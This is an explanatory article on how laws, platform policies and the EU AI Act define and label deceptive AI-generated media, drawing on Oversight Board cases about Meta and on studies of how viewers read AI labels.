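# Where definitions of deceptive AI content break down: satire, art, minor edits and the cases that tested them

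## What a definition of deceptive AI content has to decide

Deceptive AI content is a loose name for images, audio and video made or altered with artificial intelligence that people may mistake for genuine records. Texas passed the first US state law against it in election campaigns in 2019. *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, a survey by the government-relations firm MultiState, lists 31 states with such laws as of July 2026. Social media platforms and AI companies have their own rules, and labelling duties under the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Each of these rules needs a definition, because the software that can fabricate a politician's confession can also clean up a noisy recording or make an actor look younger. The definitions differ enough that courts, regulators and platforms have disagreed about the same content.

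### Synthetic media, deepfakes and cheap fakes

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that software has generated or altered, whether or not they deceive anyone. They include a film studio's computer-generated crowd as well as a forged confession. Deepfakes are a narrower category of synthetic media that realistically show a person or event and could pass for a genuine record. The word dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate videos made by swapping faces with deep learning, the branch of AI behind today's image generators.

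That origin still affects how the word "deepfake" is used. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) used a language model to sort 826 academic papers by how they understood the term. Of the 659 papers that gave or implied a definition, 94.7% described deceptive uses and 16.7% described honest ones; some described both. Legal definitions vary more on this point, and several cover realistic fabrications regardless of the maker's intent.

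In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, Paris and Donovan (2019) coined the term "cheap fakes" for manipulations that need no AI and are made with cheaper, more accessible tools. Examples include cutting a sentence out of a speech, slowing a video so that the speaker seems drunk, and putting a false caption on a real photograph. They argued that successful deception has never depended on advanced technology. If they are right, a rule that covers only deepfakes leaves out much of what misleads people.

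### The parts of a definition

Drafters have eight things to settle, though many rules leave one or two of them unspoken.

A definition first has to decide which techniques it covers. Larkin's *Regulating Election Deepfakes* (2025) compared the election laws of eighteen US states and found that all but three name a tool or method. Utah's law covers content that generative AI "substantially produced". Minnesota's law names no tool and covers anything "substantially dependent upon technical means", which includes a skilled manual edit but not a human impressionist. YouTube has moved from the broad approach to the narrow one. Its older help page, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, covered realistic work from any editing tool. The current page, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, covers only AI tools, so a creator who builds a false explosion in conventional effects software no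 longer has to disclose it. X's *Authenticity* (2025) covers even unaltered footage if its description is false. Drafters must also decide how much alteration counts, since almost nobody wants a warning on a colour correction.

A definition also has to decide what the content must depict. Many election laws cover only content that shows a real person saying or doing something that never happened, so a fabricated flood in an empty street falls outside them. YouTube's rule is broader and covers, for example, a realistic tornado moving towards a real city. The AI Act refers to "existing" persons, places and events, but the European Commission (2026), in non-binding guidelines on the Act's transparency duties, interprets this to include anything that "can plausibly exist". On that reading, an invented but believable doctor counts as a deepfake.

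Realism concerns how the thing itself looks and sounds. The European Commission gives the example of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, which falls outside its definition even if the image has photographic detail. A cartoon of a real historical event also falls outside it.

The viewer test, which is easy to confuse with realism, specifies whose mistaken belief matters. Thirteen of Larkin's eighteen states use a "reasonable person", a legal figure of ordinary care and good sense. A drafter could instead choose the likely audience. Subscribers to a satire channel know that a clip is satire, but a stranger who finds it in a search result may not. The European Commission rejects the average person as the measure for deepfakes. Under its guidelines, a false impression on children, the elderly or people with little digital literacy may be enough if they belong to the foreseeable audience. Suppose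 a cloned voice has a faint metallic ring that most adults would notice but most eight-year-olds would not. It probably falls outside a reasonable-person definition but may be covered by the Commission's.

A definition can depend on what the person who made or spread the content intended or knew, as well as on the content itself. Texas's law requires an intent to deceive. Other states, according to MultiState, hold distributors liable if they knew or should have known that the content was fabricated. Someone who shares a fake evacuation order believing it is real does not intend to deceive, but might still be careless. According to the European Commission, the maker's intention does not affect whether something is a deepfake.

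Some rules also make harm a condition. X prohibits manipulated media only where they may cause "widespread confusion on public issues", affect public safety or do serious harm, so a convincing fake clip of a film star ordering soup would be allowed. Election laws often use timing as a proxy for harm. Most of those with a time limit apply in the 90 days before a vote, on the theory that there is little time left to correct a lie.

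Exemptions exclude some content that meets a definition's other conditions, usually satire and news reporting. A news exemption lets a broadcaster show a forged speech to explain that it is forged. The AI Act's labelling duty also exempts individuals who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way. The European Commission includes people who make deepfakes privately and post them on social media in this group.

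Finally, a definition has to decide what happens to content that meets it. A platform can remove a post, reduce its reach or put a visible label on it. A regulator can impose a fine, which under the AI Act's transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An AI company can refuse to generate the image. Lawmakers can also require a machine-readable mark, either provenance metadata or an invisible watermark that software can detect. The best-known form of such metadata is Content Credentials, which is built on a technical standard called C2PA. The European Commission does not accept a machine-readable mark in place of a visible label, because viewers cannot see it. In many US states, a label is a safe harbour, meaning that it makes otherwise forbidden content lawful. However, MultiState lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as states that ban deceptive political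 deepfakes even when they are labelled.

Platforms report far more removals than labels, although public debate focuses on labels. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examines the database in which platforms must record their moderation decisions under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Between September 2023 and April 2026, platforms filed about 153 million statements under the heading of synthetic media, of which about 130 million recorded removals and 1.4 million recorded labels. A statement under this heading does not necessarily mean that the platform acted because the item was synthetic, and platforms may apply many labels that never enter the database. The figures are therefore better evidence of what platforms report than of how often they remove or label synthetic media.

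### Who applies the rule, and when

A usage policy is an AI company's rule on what customers may make with its products, and it applies earliest. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a study of image generators, lists the controls available at that stage: reviewing requests, moderating outputs and keeping logs. The company can see the customer's request, any photographs the customer supplied and perhaps the account's history. It cannot know where the file will end up or check a customer's claim that the picture is for a comedy sketch.

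Platform rules apply once somebody uploads the file. Moderators can then see the caption, the account name, the replies and how fast the post is spreading. That is more context than an AI company ever gets, but moderators seldom have much time to use it. Platforms acted on their own initiative in 98% of the statements that Sekwenz counted, and at such volumes software must do much of the work. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, studied 40 large platforms in spring 2025 and found that about a third had no specific rule for AI content and relied on their general content rules alone.

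Statutes are usually applied last. Under a typical state election law, a prosecutor or the candidate shown in the video goes to court after publication, and the judge can hear evidence about motive, audience and effect. This takes time, which matters a great deal in the week before an election. The AI Act, by contrast, requires companies that provide AI systems to build in machine-readable marks. It also requires "deployers", the organisations and professionals who use those systems, to label deepfakes by the time anyone first encounters them. The maker of a deepfake is therefore the first to apply the definition, and has to predict how an audience will react.

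### Two errors

A rule can cover too much or too little. Over-removal means taking down, refusing or penalising content that the rule's purpose gives no reason to restrict, such as a parody that fools nobody. Over-labelling, a milder error, means marking content as AI-made or deceptive when the label is unhelpful or misleading to viewers. A loophole is a gap in the rule's wording that leaves harmful content uncovered.

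Most definitions set several conditions, and content must meet all of them. Adding a condition or an exemption can only narrow what the rule covers. If a legislature adds intent to deceive, it spares the satirist but also the liar who can plausibly say he was joking. If it deletes the words "by artificial intelligence", the rule covers the slowed-down speech but also every harmless montage that meets the remaining conditions. A change that spares more harmless content therefore tends to let more deceptive content through, and a change that catches more deceptive content tends to catch more harmless content too.

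A drafter can sometimes make a definition cover less harmless content and also miss less deceptive content by replacing a condition instead of tightening or loosening it. Sekwenz suggests asking whether the use of AI "materially changes the communicative status of content". A test like that would exclude noise reduction and still cover a forged confession. But software can read a metadata tag far more easily than it can judge a change in meaning, so a platform applying the test may reintroduce some of the errors that the new wording removed.

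Errors in applying definitions are already large. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) judged a sample of 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube as a viewer with limited digital literacy might. Only 33% of the deepfakes they identified on sensitive subjects such as war and elections carried a label applied by the platform. The sample was small and the judgements were uncertain, but better drafting alone would not close a gap of that size.

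A needless label does less damage than a needless removal, so broad definitions are more appealing where a label is the only consequence. But labels can also do harm. Some of the user studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that an AI label can weaken belief in true claims and strengthen belief in misleading AI content that has no label.

### The mayor who banned dogs

Suppose a comedy page posts a photorealistic AI video of a town's real mayor announcing a ban on dogs, with a caption calling it a sketch. A resident then reposts the video unaltered to a neighbourhood group, without the caption.

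| Part | Comedy page, with caption | Neighbourhood group, no caption |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | AI-generated | Same |
| Subject | A real person, an invented speech | Same |
| Realism | Photorealistic | Same |
| Viewer test | A reasonable person gets the joke; a child may not | A reasonable person may well believe it |
| Intent or knowledge | To amuse | Unknown: the resident may be lying, joking or fooled |
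| Harm | Slight | Confusion over a local rule, perhaps angry calls to the town hall |
| Exemption | Satire | Satire, if anyone can still recognise it |
| Consequence | Nothing, or a discreet label | A prominent label, or removal |

The caption matters most under a reasonable-person test. A rule designed for the most easily misled viewers might have covered the video from the start, because many people watch a clip without reading the text beside it. If the resident believed the video, neither person intended to deceive anyone, so a law that requires such intent applies to neither of them, even though half the town may now think its dogs are illegal. The resident also did the damage without AI, through an ordinary cheap-fake edit that stripped away the context.

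Whether the two posts are allowed, or need a label, depends on which existing rule applies. YouTube requires disclosure whenever AI makes a real person appear to say something they did not say, and its published list of exempt content does not include satire, so the video would need a label in both posts. X allows people to share manipulated media in non-deceptive ways, which protects the comedy page. The repost looks more likely to break X's rule, but confusion about a dog ban in one town may not count as widespread. A state election law would probably not apply to either post unless the mayor was a candidate and the vote was near.

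The AI company received one request, for a realistic video of a named official announcing something false. It had to decide how to respond before any caption existed, so one answer had to cover both posts.

Under the AI Act, whoever runs a comedy page that earns regular income is a deployer and must give viewers some disclosure if the sketch counts as a deepfake, though a lighter form is enough for obvious satire. The resident, who only passed on someone else's video, is not a deployer and has no duty to disclose. The European Commission does not expect deployers to plan for reposts beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee, but someone running a public page can foresee a good deal of sharing. A notice inside the picture would have stayed on the video when it was shared with the neighbourhood group, unless the resident had cropped it out.

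## A rule limited to AI-made speech: Meta and the altered Biden video

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, adopted a rule on manipulated media in January 2020. As the rule stood in 2023, Meta removed a video if it met three conditions: it had been edited or synthesised with AI or machine learning, beyond adjustments for clarity or quality; an average person would not notice the edit; and the video was likely to convince that person that its subject "said words that they did not say". Parody and satire were exempt. Meta (2020) explained that many edits, such as a filter on a photograph, are benign, but that others are "not apparent and could mislead".

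A seven-second clip of President Joe Biden tested the rule in May 2023. The original footage was from October 2022, when Biden went to vote with his adult granddaughter, a first-time voter. They exchanged "I Voted" stickers, and he placed one above her chest, where she told him to put it, then kissed her on the cheek. Somebody looped the moment when his hand touched her, so that he appeared to be groping her. The version posted in May added a song with a sexual lyric and a caption calling Biden "a sick pedophile". Another user reported the post, but Meta closed the report without review. The user appealed, and a human reviewer left the post up. The user then went to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not.

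### Why the rule missed the clip

In *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), the Oversight Board agreed with Meta that the rule did not cover the clip, for two reasons that were each enough to keep the post up. The rule applied only to content made with AI, which the editor had not used. It also covered only invented speech, and the clip showed Biden doing something he had not done.

The viewer test was a further obstacle because an average person could see that the footage had been edited to jump back and forth. A majority of the Board accepted that the clip might still mislead people about what Biden had done, but not by disguising the edit. A minority thought that it fell within the spirit of the rule because it could mislead an average user. Meta's wording covered only edits that viewers would fail to notice, although a viewer can notice a loop and still come away believing that the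 president molested his granddaughter.

The Board let the post stand but called the rule "incoherent" and asked Meta to rewrite it. Meta said that when it introduced the rule, it considered videos of speech the most misleading kind and the easiest to detect reliably. The Board doubted that this was still true. It also saw no sense in leaving out audio, which gives a listener fewer clues that something is wrong. Almost all the experts it consulted opposed limiting the rule to AI-made content. Edits made without AI were more common at the time and not necessarily less misleading, and most phones could make them. The Board added that nobody could reliably separate AI-made content from other content at Meta's scale.

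The Board also criticized the rule for not specifying the harms it was meant to prevent. Under the human rights standards the Board applies, protecting the right to vote can justify restricting speech, but preventing people from being misled is not in itself a good enough reason. The Board therefore recommended that Meta specify those harms, extend the rule to cover audio, content showing people doing things they did not do, and any editing method, and label posts that broke no other rule instead of removing them.

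### From removal to labels

The Board preferred labels because human rights law calls for the least restrictive measure that achieves the aim. Labeling leaves the speech in place without Meta taking a position on the claim behind it, and does less damage when a moderator misjudges a video. The Board argued that removal can breed distrust and accusations of a cover-up. Meta could still remove false information about how or when to vote under a separate rule. Some members disagreed and would have removed the Biden clip. In their view, false evidence of a serious crime was defamatory and damaged elections, and only removal would prevent that harm.

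Meta accepted the majority's argument in April 2024. Its *Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media* described transparency and additional context as "now the better way" to handle such material, and cited opinion surveys and expert consultations as well as the Board's advice. Meta began labelling in May 2024 and stopped removing videos solely under the old rule that July. In *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, the Oversight Board welcomed the new labels, which went further than it had asked by covering images. The Board had advised leaving photographs out for the time being because it feared that Meta would label only a small share of them and so make the rest look trustworthy.

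Meta now has three labels. It has not published its own account of them, so the fullest public account is in the Oversight Board's decisions, including *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* and *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*.

| Label | Threshold | Who or what applies it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info (at first "Made with AI") | Metadata in a still image indicates AI, or the uploader discloses AI use | Software, automatically |
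| High Risk | Realistic content with reliable signs of digital creation or alteration, and a "particularly high risk" of seriously misleading people about an issue that matters to the public | Meta's in-house policy teams, after human review |
| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs that someone used AI | The same teams |

None of these labels lowers a post's ranking or removes it from recommendations. Someone who tries to reshare a post with a High Risk label sees a pop-up warning first. Meta also requires users to disclose realistic video or audio that they have digitally created or altered, and may penalise those who do not.

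The High Risk label covers any digital alteration, and invented actions as well as invented words, so it closes both gaps that let the Biden clip through. The post would still probably not have qualified, because the loop was obvious, fewer than 30 people had seen that copy, and the presidential election was 18 months away.

### A Serbian crowd chanting for Duterte

A better test of the wider rule came in March 2025, when Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, arrived in the Netherlands under arrest to face charges at the International Criminal Court. Someone took footage of a protest in Serbia and added a chant of "Duterte!", a Filipino protest song and the text "Netherland". The edited video appeared to show a rally of his supporters, although people in the crowd were holding the Serbian flag. One post of the video drew about 100,000 views, and the Board reviewed another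 user's reshare of it.

Meta's software flagged the original post as possible misinformation, temporarily lowered it in the feeds of users outside the United States and queued it for the independent fact-checkers who work with the company, but they never got to it. They had already rated similar videos false, but Meta automatically extends a rating only to identical or nearly identical posts, and the protest song made this one too different to match. Looser matching, however, might put a "false" label on a copy whose soundtrack debunks the video.

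Meta did not consider a High Risk label until the Board took the case. By then the post was more than two months old, and Meta thought it no longer worth labelling. The company also argued that the post, published two months before the next Philippine election, would not have needed the label when it was new. Meta reserves the label for content posted close to "a critical event, such as an election", when fact-checkers and other users have too little time to correct a falsehood.

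In November 2025 the Oversight Board agreed that the post should stay up but held that it needed a High Risk label, because adding the chants and the text to real footage was a digital alteration even without AI, and the arrest of a former head of state was a critical event in its own right. The Board objected that Meta's published rule did not mention critical events, so users could not know that the label depended on one. Meta had dropped the AI condition but then narrowed the rule again by adding an unpublished condition about timing.

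That condition is also hard to reconcile with Meta's earlier reasoning. The company had justified removals by arguing that further discussion often cannot correct false beliefs about manipulated media. In the Philippine case, it withheld even a label because there were two months for discussion to correct such beliefs. The Board had found no evidence for the earlier claim, and Meta may have changed its mind, but the two positions would lead to quite different rules.

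### The Haifa video and the proposed AI standard

The Haifa video was made with AI, so it would have met even the old rule's condition on technique. On 15 June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news outlet posted a video of ruined buildings with the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The user who posted it was in the Philippines. The page had 161,000 followers, and the video drew more than 700,000 views. Unrealistic white birds flew through the scene, and some commenters pointed out that the video was AI-made. Agence France-Presse, a news agency that also checks facts for Meta, had identified a very similar TikTok video as fake.

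Six users reported the post nine times, but no human reviewed it. Meta's software sent it to fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but they did not rate it. *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) reports that when the Board selected the case, Meta maintained that the post did not break its misinformation rules, under which it removes falsehoods likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm. Meta also defended not labelling the post, saying that the uploader had not disclosed any use of AI and nobody had escalated the post to the policy teams. By the time those teams saw it, they thought it was too late for a label to be useful. After the Board asked about the people running the page, Meta disabled three accounts for misrepresentation, manipulating engagement and links to a disabled account, which also removed the page and the video.

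The Oversight Board ruled in March 2026 that the video did not meet the threshold for removal but that Meta should have given it a High Risk AI label. The failure was in how Meta applied its labels, not in the definition. Meta could detect AI metadata only in still images, so a video could get a label only if the uploader disclosed using AI or an employee escalated it to the policy teams. A page pretending to report live from a war would not disclose that. The Board asked Meta to use both High Risk labels much more often and to improve how posts are escalated to the people who can apply them. Some members also wanted Meta to limit the reach of labelled posts during armed conflicts.

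The most ambitious of the Board's seven recommendations was that Meta write separate rules for AI-generated content, covering provenance, labels and disclosure. Meta currently handles these topics in its misinformation policy, although many people who use AI are not trying to deceive anyone. The Board argued that combining AI-generated content with misinformation could confuse users about what a label means.

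Meta replied on 8 May 2026 and declined to create the separate standard. Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, writes in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that the company described three recommendations on provenance, watermarks and detection as partly implemented, and considered that its existing crisis procedures already met a fourth. It was still "assessing the feasibility" of applying High Risk labels more often and of publishing the penalties for failing to disclose. Mansour noted that a few earlier recommendations had spent more than two years at that stage. In September 2026 Meta's labelling rules were still part of its misinformation policy.

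### Should a definition ignore technique?

The Serbian video is good evidence for the Board's view that the editing method should not matter. It spread widely during a political crisis, but a rule limited to AI would not have covered it because it was made with simple editing tools. The European Union takes the same approach as the Board by imposing a duty on the largest platforms that applies whatever tool was used.

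But people edit most of the videos they post. They trim them, add music and put text on the screen, as the maker of the Duterte video did. If a rule covers every kind of alteration, requiring that a video be altered excludes very little, and moderators have to rely on the condition that the content misleads. In 2024 the Oversight Board had argued that rules on manipulated media carry less risk of bias than other misinformation rules, because moderators judge how a message was made, not whether its claims are true. That advantage largely disappears with ordinary edits. A moderator could not tell from the soundtrack that the Duterte video was deceptive. Somebody had to do a fact-checker's work and find out where the crowd was and what it was protesting about.

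A rule that applies regardless of technique still leaves a gap if it requires an alteration. The original Duterte post had the caption "Netherlands supporters". If its maker had put that caption on unaltered Serbian footage, the post would have made the same false claim without meeting Meta's definition of manipulated media, though fact-checkers could still have rated it false. X's rule does not require an alteration.

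A definition based on AI is attractive mainly because software can apply it. Many image generators embed metadata that Meta can read automatically, and a looped clip contains nothing comparable. But not every generator adds such metadata, users can easily remove it, and Meta's system did not read it in video. An AI-only rule therefore excludes fakes made without AI and doesn't reliably catch deepfakes. Meta's current division makes more sense in principle. The routine AI Info label depends on technique, while the more serious High Risk label depends on the danger of deception, so harmless montages don't receive it. But people have to judge that danger, and Meta has assigned only a small number of them to do so.

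### Labels that seldom appear

Meta also did not label an eight-second AI-made video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar, posted in November 2025. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026), Meta thought the video didn't need a label because it was comic and was posted too far ahead of the April 2026 election. The case lapsed in May 2026 because the user had deleted the post.

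The EFCSN (2026), a European network of fact-checking organisations, had urged the Board to reject both of Meta's reasons. It wants a label wherever there is a reasonable risk of deceiving a significant part of the public, even if the maker was joking or the next election is far off. It argued that a label does not spoil a joke. The network acknowledged that, to its knowledge, no technology reliably detects and labels AI-made content. To apply the network's lower threshold, Meta would therefore have to use much more human review or accept many more mistakes.

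Meta's next case involved almost exactly the kind of video its 2023 rule had targeted. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an apparently AI-made video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to make inflammatory remarks about refugees that she had never made. The sound did not quite match her face. Meta might have removed the video under the old rule if it had decided that an average person would miss the mismatch, but it concluded that the video did not even need a label under the new one.

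In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech against refugees. On the separate question of deception, a majority would have left it up with a High Risk AI label, while one minority thought an AI Info label was enough. Another minority favoured removal, partly because Meta applies so few AI labels in practice. The Board called Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" when it ruled on this video and a second deepfake on the same day, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026).

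The minority that favoured removal had a point that the 2024 decision did not fully answer. The Board had recommended labels as a less restrictive way to protect viewers, but this works only if Meta applies them, and it had put none on the Serbian footage, the Haifa video, the Magyar video or the councillor's deepfake. A few cases that the Board chose for their difficulty cannot establish how often Meta fails to label such content. They do weaken the argument that a label could have replaced removal in those cases, because viewers got neither.

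## When an edit counts as manipulation: "Made with AI" labels on real photographs

Meta's routine AI label had the opposite fault from its High Risk labels. In May 2024, soon after Meta introduced it as "Made with AI", it began appearing on ordinary photographs. The photographer Peter Yan posted a picture he had taken of Mount Fuji, and Instagram automatically labelled it. Yan complained to Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, that he had used no generative AI and had only cleaned up some spots in Adobe Photoshop. But he had removed a rubbish bin with one of Photoshop's generative tools, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024). The label later disappeared.

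### One speck, two tools

PetaPixel, a photography news site, repeated the edit on a smaller scale by removing a tiny mark from a picture of the Galata Tower in Istanbul. Instagram labeled the photo when the mark was removed with Generative Fill, but did not when it was removed with ordinary retouching tools (the Spot Healing Brush, the Clone Stamp or Content-Aware Fill), although the result looked the same. Generative Fill is a Photoshop tool that uses an AI model to fill a selected area with new pixels.

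The difference was in the provenance metadata. After a Generative Fill edit, Photoshop attached a C2PA record to the file that listed the actions taken, named Adobe's image generator Firefly as the software involved, and gave a code for the type of source. Adobe Lightroom's Generative Remove tool also ran on Firefly, but it was still in early release and did not yet attach such a record. PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) reports that its writer used the tool to delete a whole lamppost and no label appeared.

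Instagram reduced the record to a yes-or-no label. When the same writer used Generative Fill to replace his dog with a kitten, he got the same label as he had for removing a speck of dust. SmartCompany, an Australian business news site, reported that Meta labelled a street scene posted by the technology commentator Tyler Stalman with one sign edited out, but did not label the same scene when he added cartoonish monsters and a burning truck and stripped the metadata. Anyone could strip the metadata by taking a screenshot.

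Meta said only that it relied on "industry-standard indicators", so outsiders still have to infer which ones. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, written by the body that maintains the news industry's photo metadata standards, discusses tests that the online publication Indicator ran in March 2026. It concludes that Instagram seems to read IPTC's own source-type field but not the C2PA records where OpenAI and Google put the same information. If so, Instagram can miss an image generated entirely by either company's tools.

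Photographers objected mostly that the label could damage their reputations. Eric Paré makes light paintings, long-exposure photographs that look unreal, and he depends on his audience knowing that he stages them in front of the camera. PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) reports that Instagram labelled some of them after he used an AI program to remove image noise. heise online's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated* reports that Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, complained that Instagram had practically forced him to use the label.

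### Meta's two repairs

In July 2024 Meta renamed the label "AI info" and acknowledged that "minor modifications using AI, such as retouching tools" had been triggering it, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*. The new name sounded less like an accusation, but the same photographs still got the label. In September, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024), Meta moved the label from the post into a menu for images that AI had only edited.

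Meta still puts "AI info" on a post when it finds a signal that AI created the image. If the signal indicates only that AI modified the image, viewers have to open the post's options to find out. Using an AI tool to resize a picture or change its colours may be enough to add the signal for modification. Meta's disclosure requirement for realistic video and audio does not cover images.

Adobe had asked for a similar policy. Andy Parsons, who runs its Content Authenticity Initiative, told PetaPixel that platforms should label an image as AI-made only if it was "wholly AI generated", and otherwise let viewers inspect the full editing record. This approach protects photographers like Yan. Meta now distinguishes generated images from edited ones, which its software can do by reading the file, but it still does not distinguish harmless edits from deceptive ones. The notice for a picture with a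 burning truck inserted into a real street, or a new face on a real body, goes into the same menu as the notice for a picture with a speck removed, unless an employee decides that the picture deserves a High Risk label.

### How viewers read the label

The photographers assumed that people who saw "Made with AI" would think less of the picture. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this, from a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Everyone saw the same 24 simulated social media posts and said whether they believed each one. Half the posts had real photographs and half had AI-generated images, and in each half six claims were true and six false. One group saw no labels, and a second saw labels on all the AI images. In a third group, a third of the posts were mislabeled, so some real photographs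 carried the label and some AI images did not.

Labels helped a little with the posts they were meant for, false claims illustrated with AI images. Participants rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims that came with real photographs. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and the lack of one as a sign that it was true. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 on a standard measure of discrimination, where zero means guessing, against 0.47 for the group without labels.

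This supports the photographers only indirectly, because the true claims that fared worse were attached to entirely AI-generated images. Wrong labels on real photographs did not significantly change how people judged those posts. But each participant in the third group saw only four such photographs, so the study could easily have missed an effect. It also did not test retouched photographs.

Other studies suggest that the size of the effect depends on what is labelled. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and reduced people's stated willingness to share the images by less. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) gave a representative sample of British adults an article to read. Those who saw it labelled as AI-generated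 thought it less accurate, but the label had few wider effects. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested arguments about public policy on 1,601 Americans. Of those told that an AI or a human expert had written the message, 92% believed the label, but it did not change how accurate they thought the message was or how much it persuaded them.

One possible explanation is that readers can weigh an argument without knowing who wrote it, but have to take a report partly on trust. A photograph offered as a record of something is more like a report, so an unwarranted label would do more harm there. The person who posts the photograph may also lose trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI lost some of their audience's trust, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

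Höltervennhoff and colleagues also ran focus groups with 18 participants, who disagreed about whether and how to label small edits. A few saw no need to label background touch-ups and filters, because conventional filters had gone unlabelled for years. Somewhat more wanted every AI edit labelled, because they thought it was too hard to tell when a subtle change had altered an image's meaning. Some suggested a separate label such as "edited with AI", though one participant worried that this would make the system too complicated.

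### Minor edits on YouTube and TikTok

YouTube leaves that judgement to creators. They don't have to disclose an AI edit that is mainly aesthetic and could not "mislead the viewer about what actually happened", such as a beauty filter, colour adjustment, background blur, sharpening or audio repair. YouTube also exempts AI-made backdrops that make a car seem to be moving, an effect film-makers have long created by other means. But creators must disclose AI-generated extra footage of a real place, such as a surfer in Maui in a promotional travel video, or a clip that seems to show hospital workers turning away the sick.

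The definition is better than the list, which exempts all beauty filters. A beauty filter is harmless in most videos, but in a face cream review it could mislead viewers about the cream's effect. The definition would require the reviewer to disclose it.

YouTube also applies labels automatically, which could repeat the 2024 problem. It may label any video that contains C2PA metadata, and the creator cannot change a label applied for this reason, though creators can correct most mistakes by YouTube's own detection systems. A creator whose software records a trivial AI edit may therefore be unable to remove a label for an edit they had no duty to disclose. YouTube says it puts labels for minor edits in the video's description rather than on the player, which reduces the harm.

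TikTok has based its labelling rule on how extensively AI edited the material. Its July 2024 help page, which survives in a preserved copy, counted any image of a real event that AI had altered as AI-generated content, but asked for labels only where AI had "completely generated or significantly edited" the material. One difficulty in writing the rule was deciding which edits were significant, according to *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, a case study from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with technology companies on such policies. By November 2025 the platform required labels on realistic AI-generated content. TikTok (2025) reported that it had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos using creators' disclosures, its own detection models and C2PA metadata.

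"Significantly" can easily be taken to mean how much of the image changed. Replacing a grey sky with a blue one changes half the picture but perhaps nothing important. Removing a knife from a man's hand makes viewers misunderstand the scene, even though only a small patch changes. YouTube's wording handles these two cases better because it is based on what the viewer will believe.

### The European exception for standard editing

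Under the EU's AI Act the decision comes earlier, because providers, the companies behind the AI systems, must add the machine-readable marks. This duty, in Article 50(2), has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems released on or after that day. Older systems had until 2 December 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains. The extra four months came from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council of the EU adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me*.

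Providers do not have to mark output when the system only assists with "standard editing", or when it does not substantially alter the material the user supplied or its meaning. The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines describe standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. An edit that materially changes the content's "meaning, style or intent" goes beyond standard editing. A system that can do both kinds of work has to mark only the output that isn't exempt. The Commission lists removing dust spots caused by a dirty lens as an exempt edit, so it would not require a mark today, whichever tool was used.

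Other edits are harder to classify. Minor colour correction needs no mark, but changing a person's skin colour does, and so does darkening a picture so heavily that its message changes. These can all be the same technical operation. A photographer who corrects the greenish cast of office lighting changes the colour of every face in the room, though only to bring it closer to what people there saw. The Commission also exempts colourising black-and-white pictures, even though the software has to guess everyone's skin tone. A wrong guess could misrepresent a person as much as a deliberate change.

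Removing people raises the same difficulty. The Commission gives deleting a passer-by as an example of a background edit that may be too insignificant to matter under the duty to label deepfakes visibly. Under the separate marking duty, it requires a mark when removing a person changes the "meaning and substance" of an image. Suppose someone erases a man from the edge of a photograph of a minister outside a hotel. The edit is trivial if he was a tourist, but it removes evidence if he was a lobbyist whom the minister denies having met. The software makes the same change in both cases, and the two files could carry identical metadata.

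The Commission treats edited backgrounds differently depending on where the picture will appear. An advertiser who replaces the background behind a real car for aesthetic reasons probably does not create a deepfake, as long as the advertisement does not mislead anyone about the car. Substantial AI editing of background details in a news photograph, beyond normal editorial practice, may create one, because readers expect the background to show what was really there. Meta is stricter about advertisements. Its rules list generating a background among the edits that may be significant enough for an "AI info" label.

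In all three pairs, the outcome depends on whether the edit changes what people take the picture to show, and metadata cannot measure that. Metadata can record the tool and time of an edit, and it could also record the location. *Unspectacular Feed* proposes showing viewers which regions of an image AI altered, which would at least let them see that the change was a speck in the sky. But as the example of the man in the raincoat shows, the location and size of an edit do not determine what it means.

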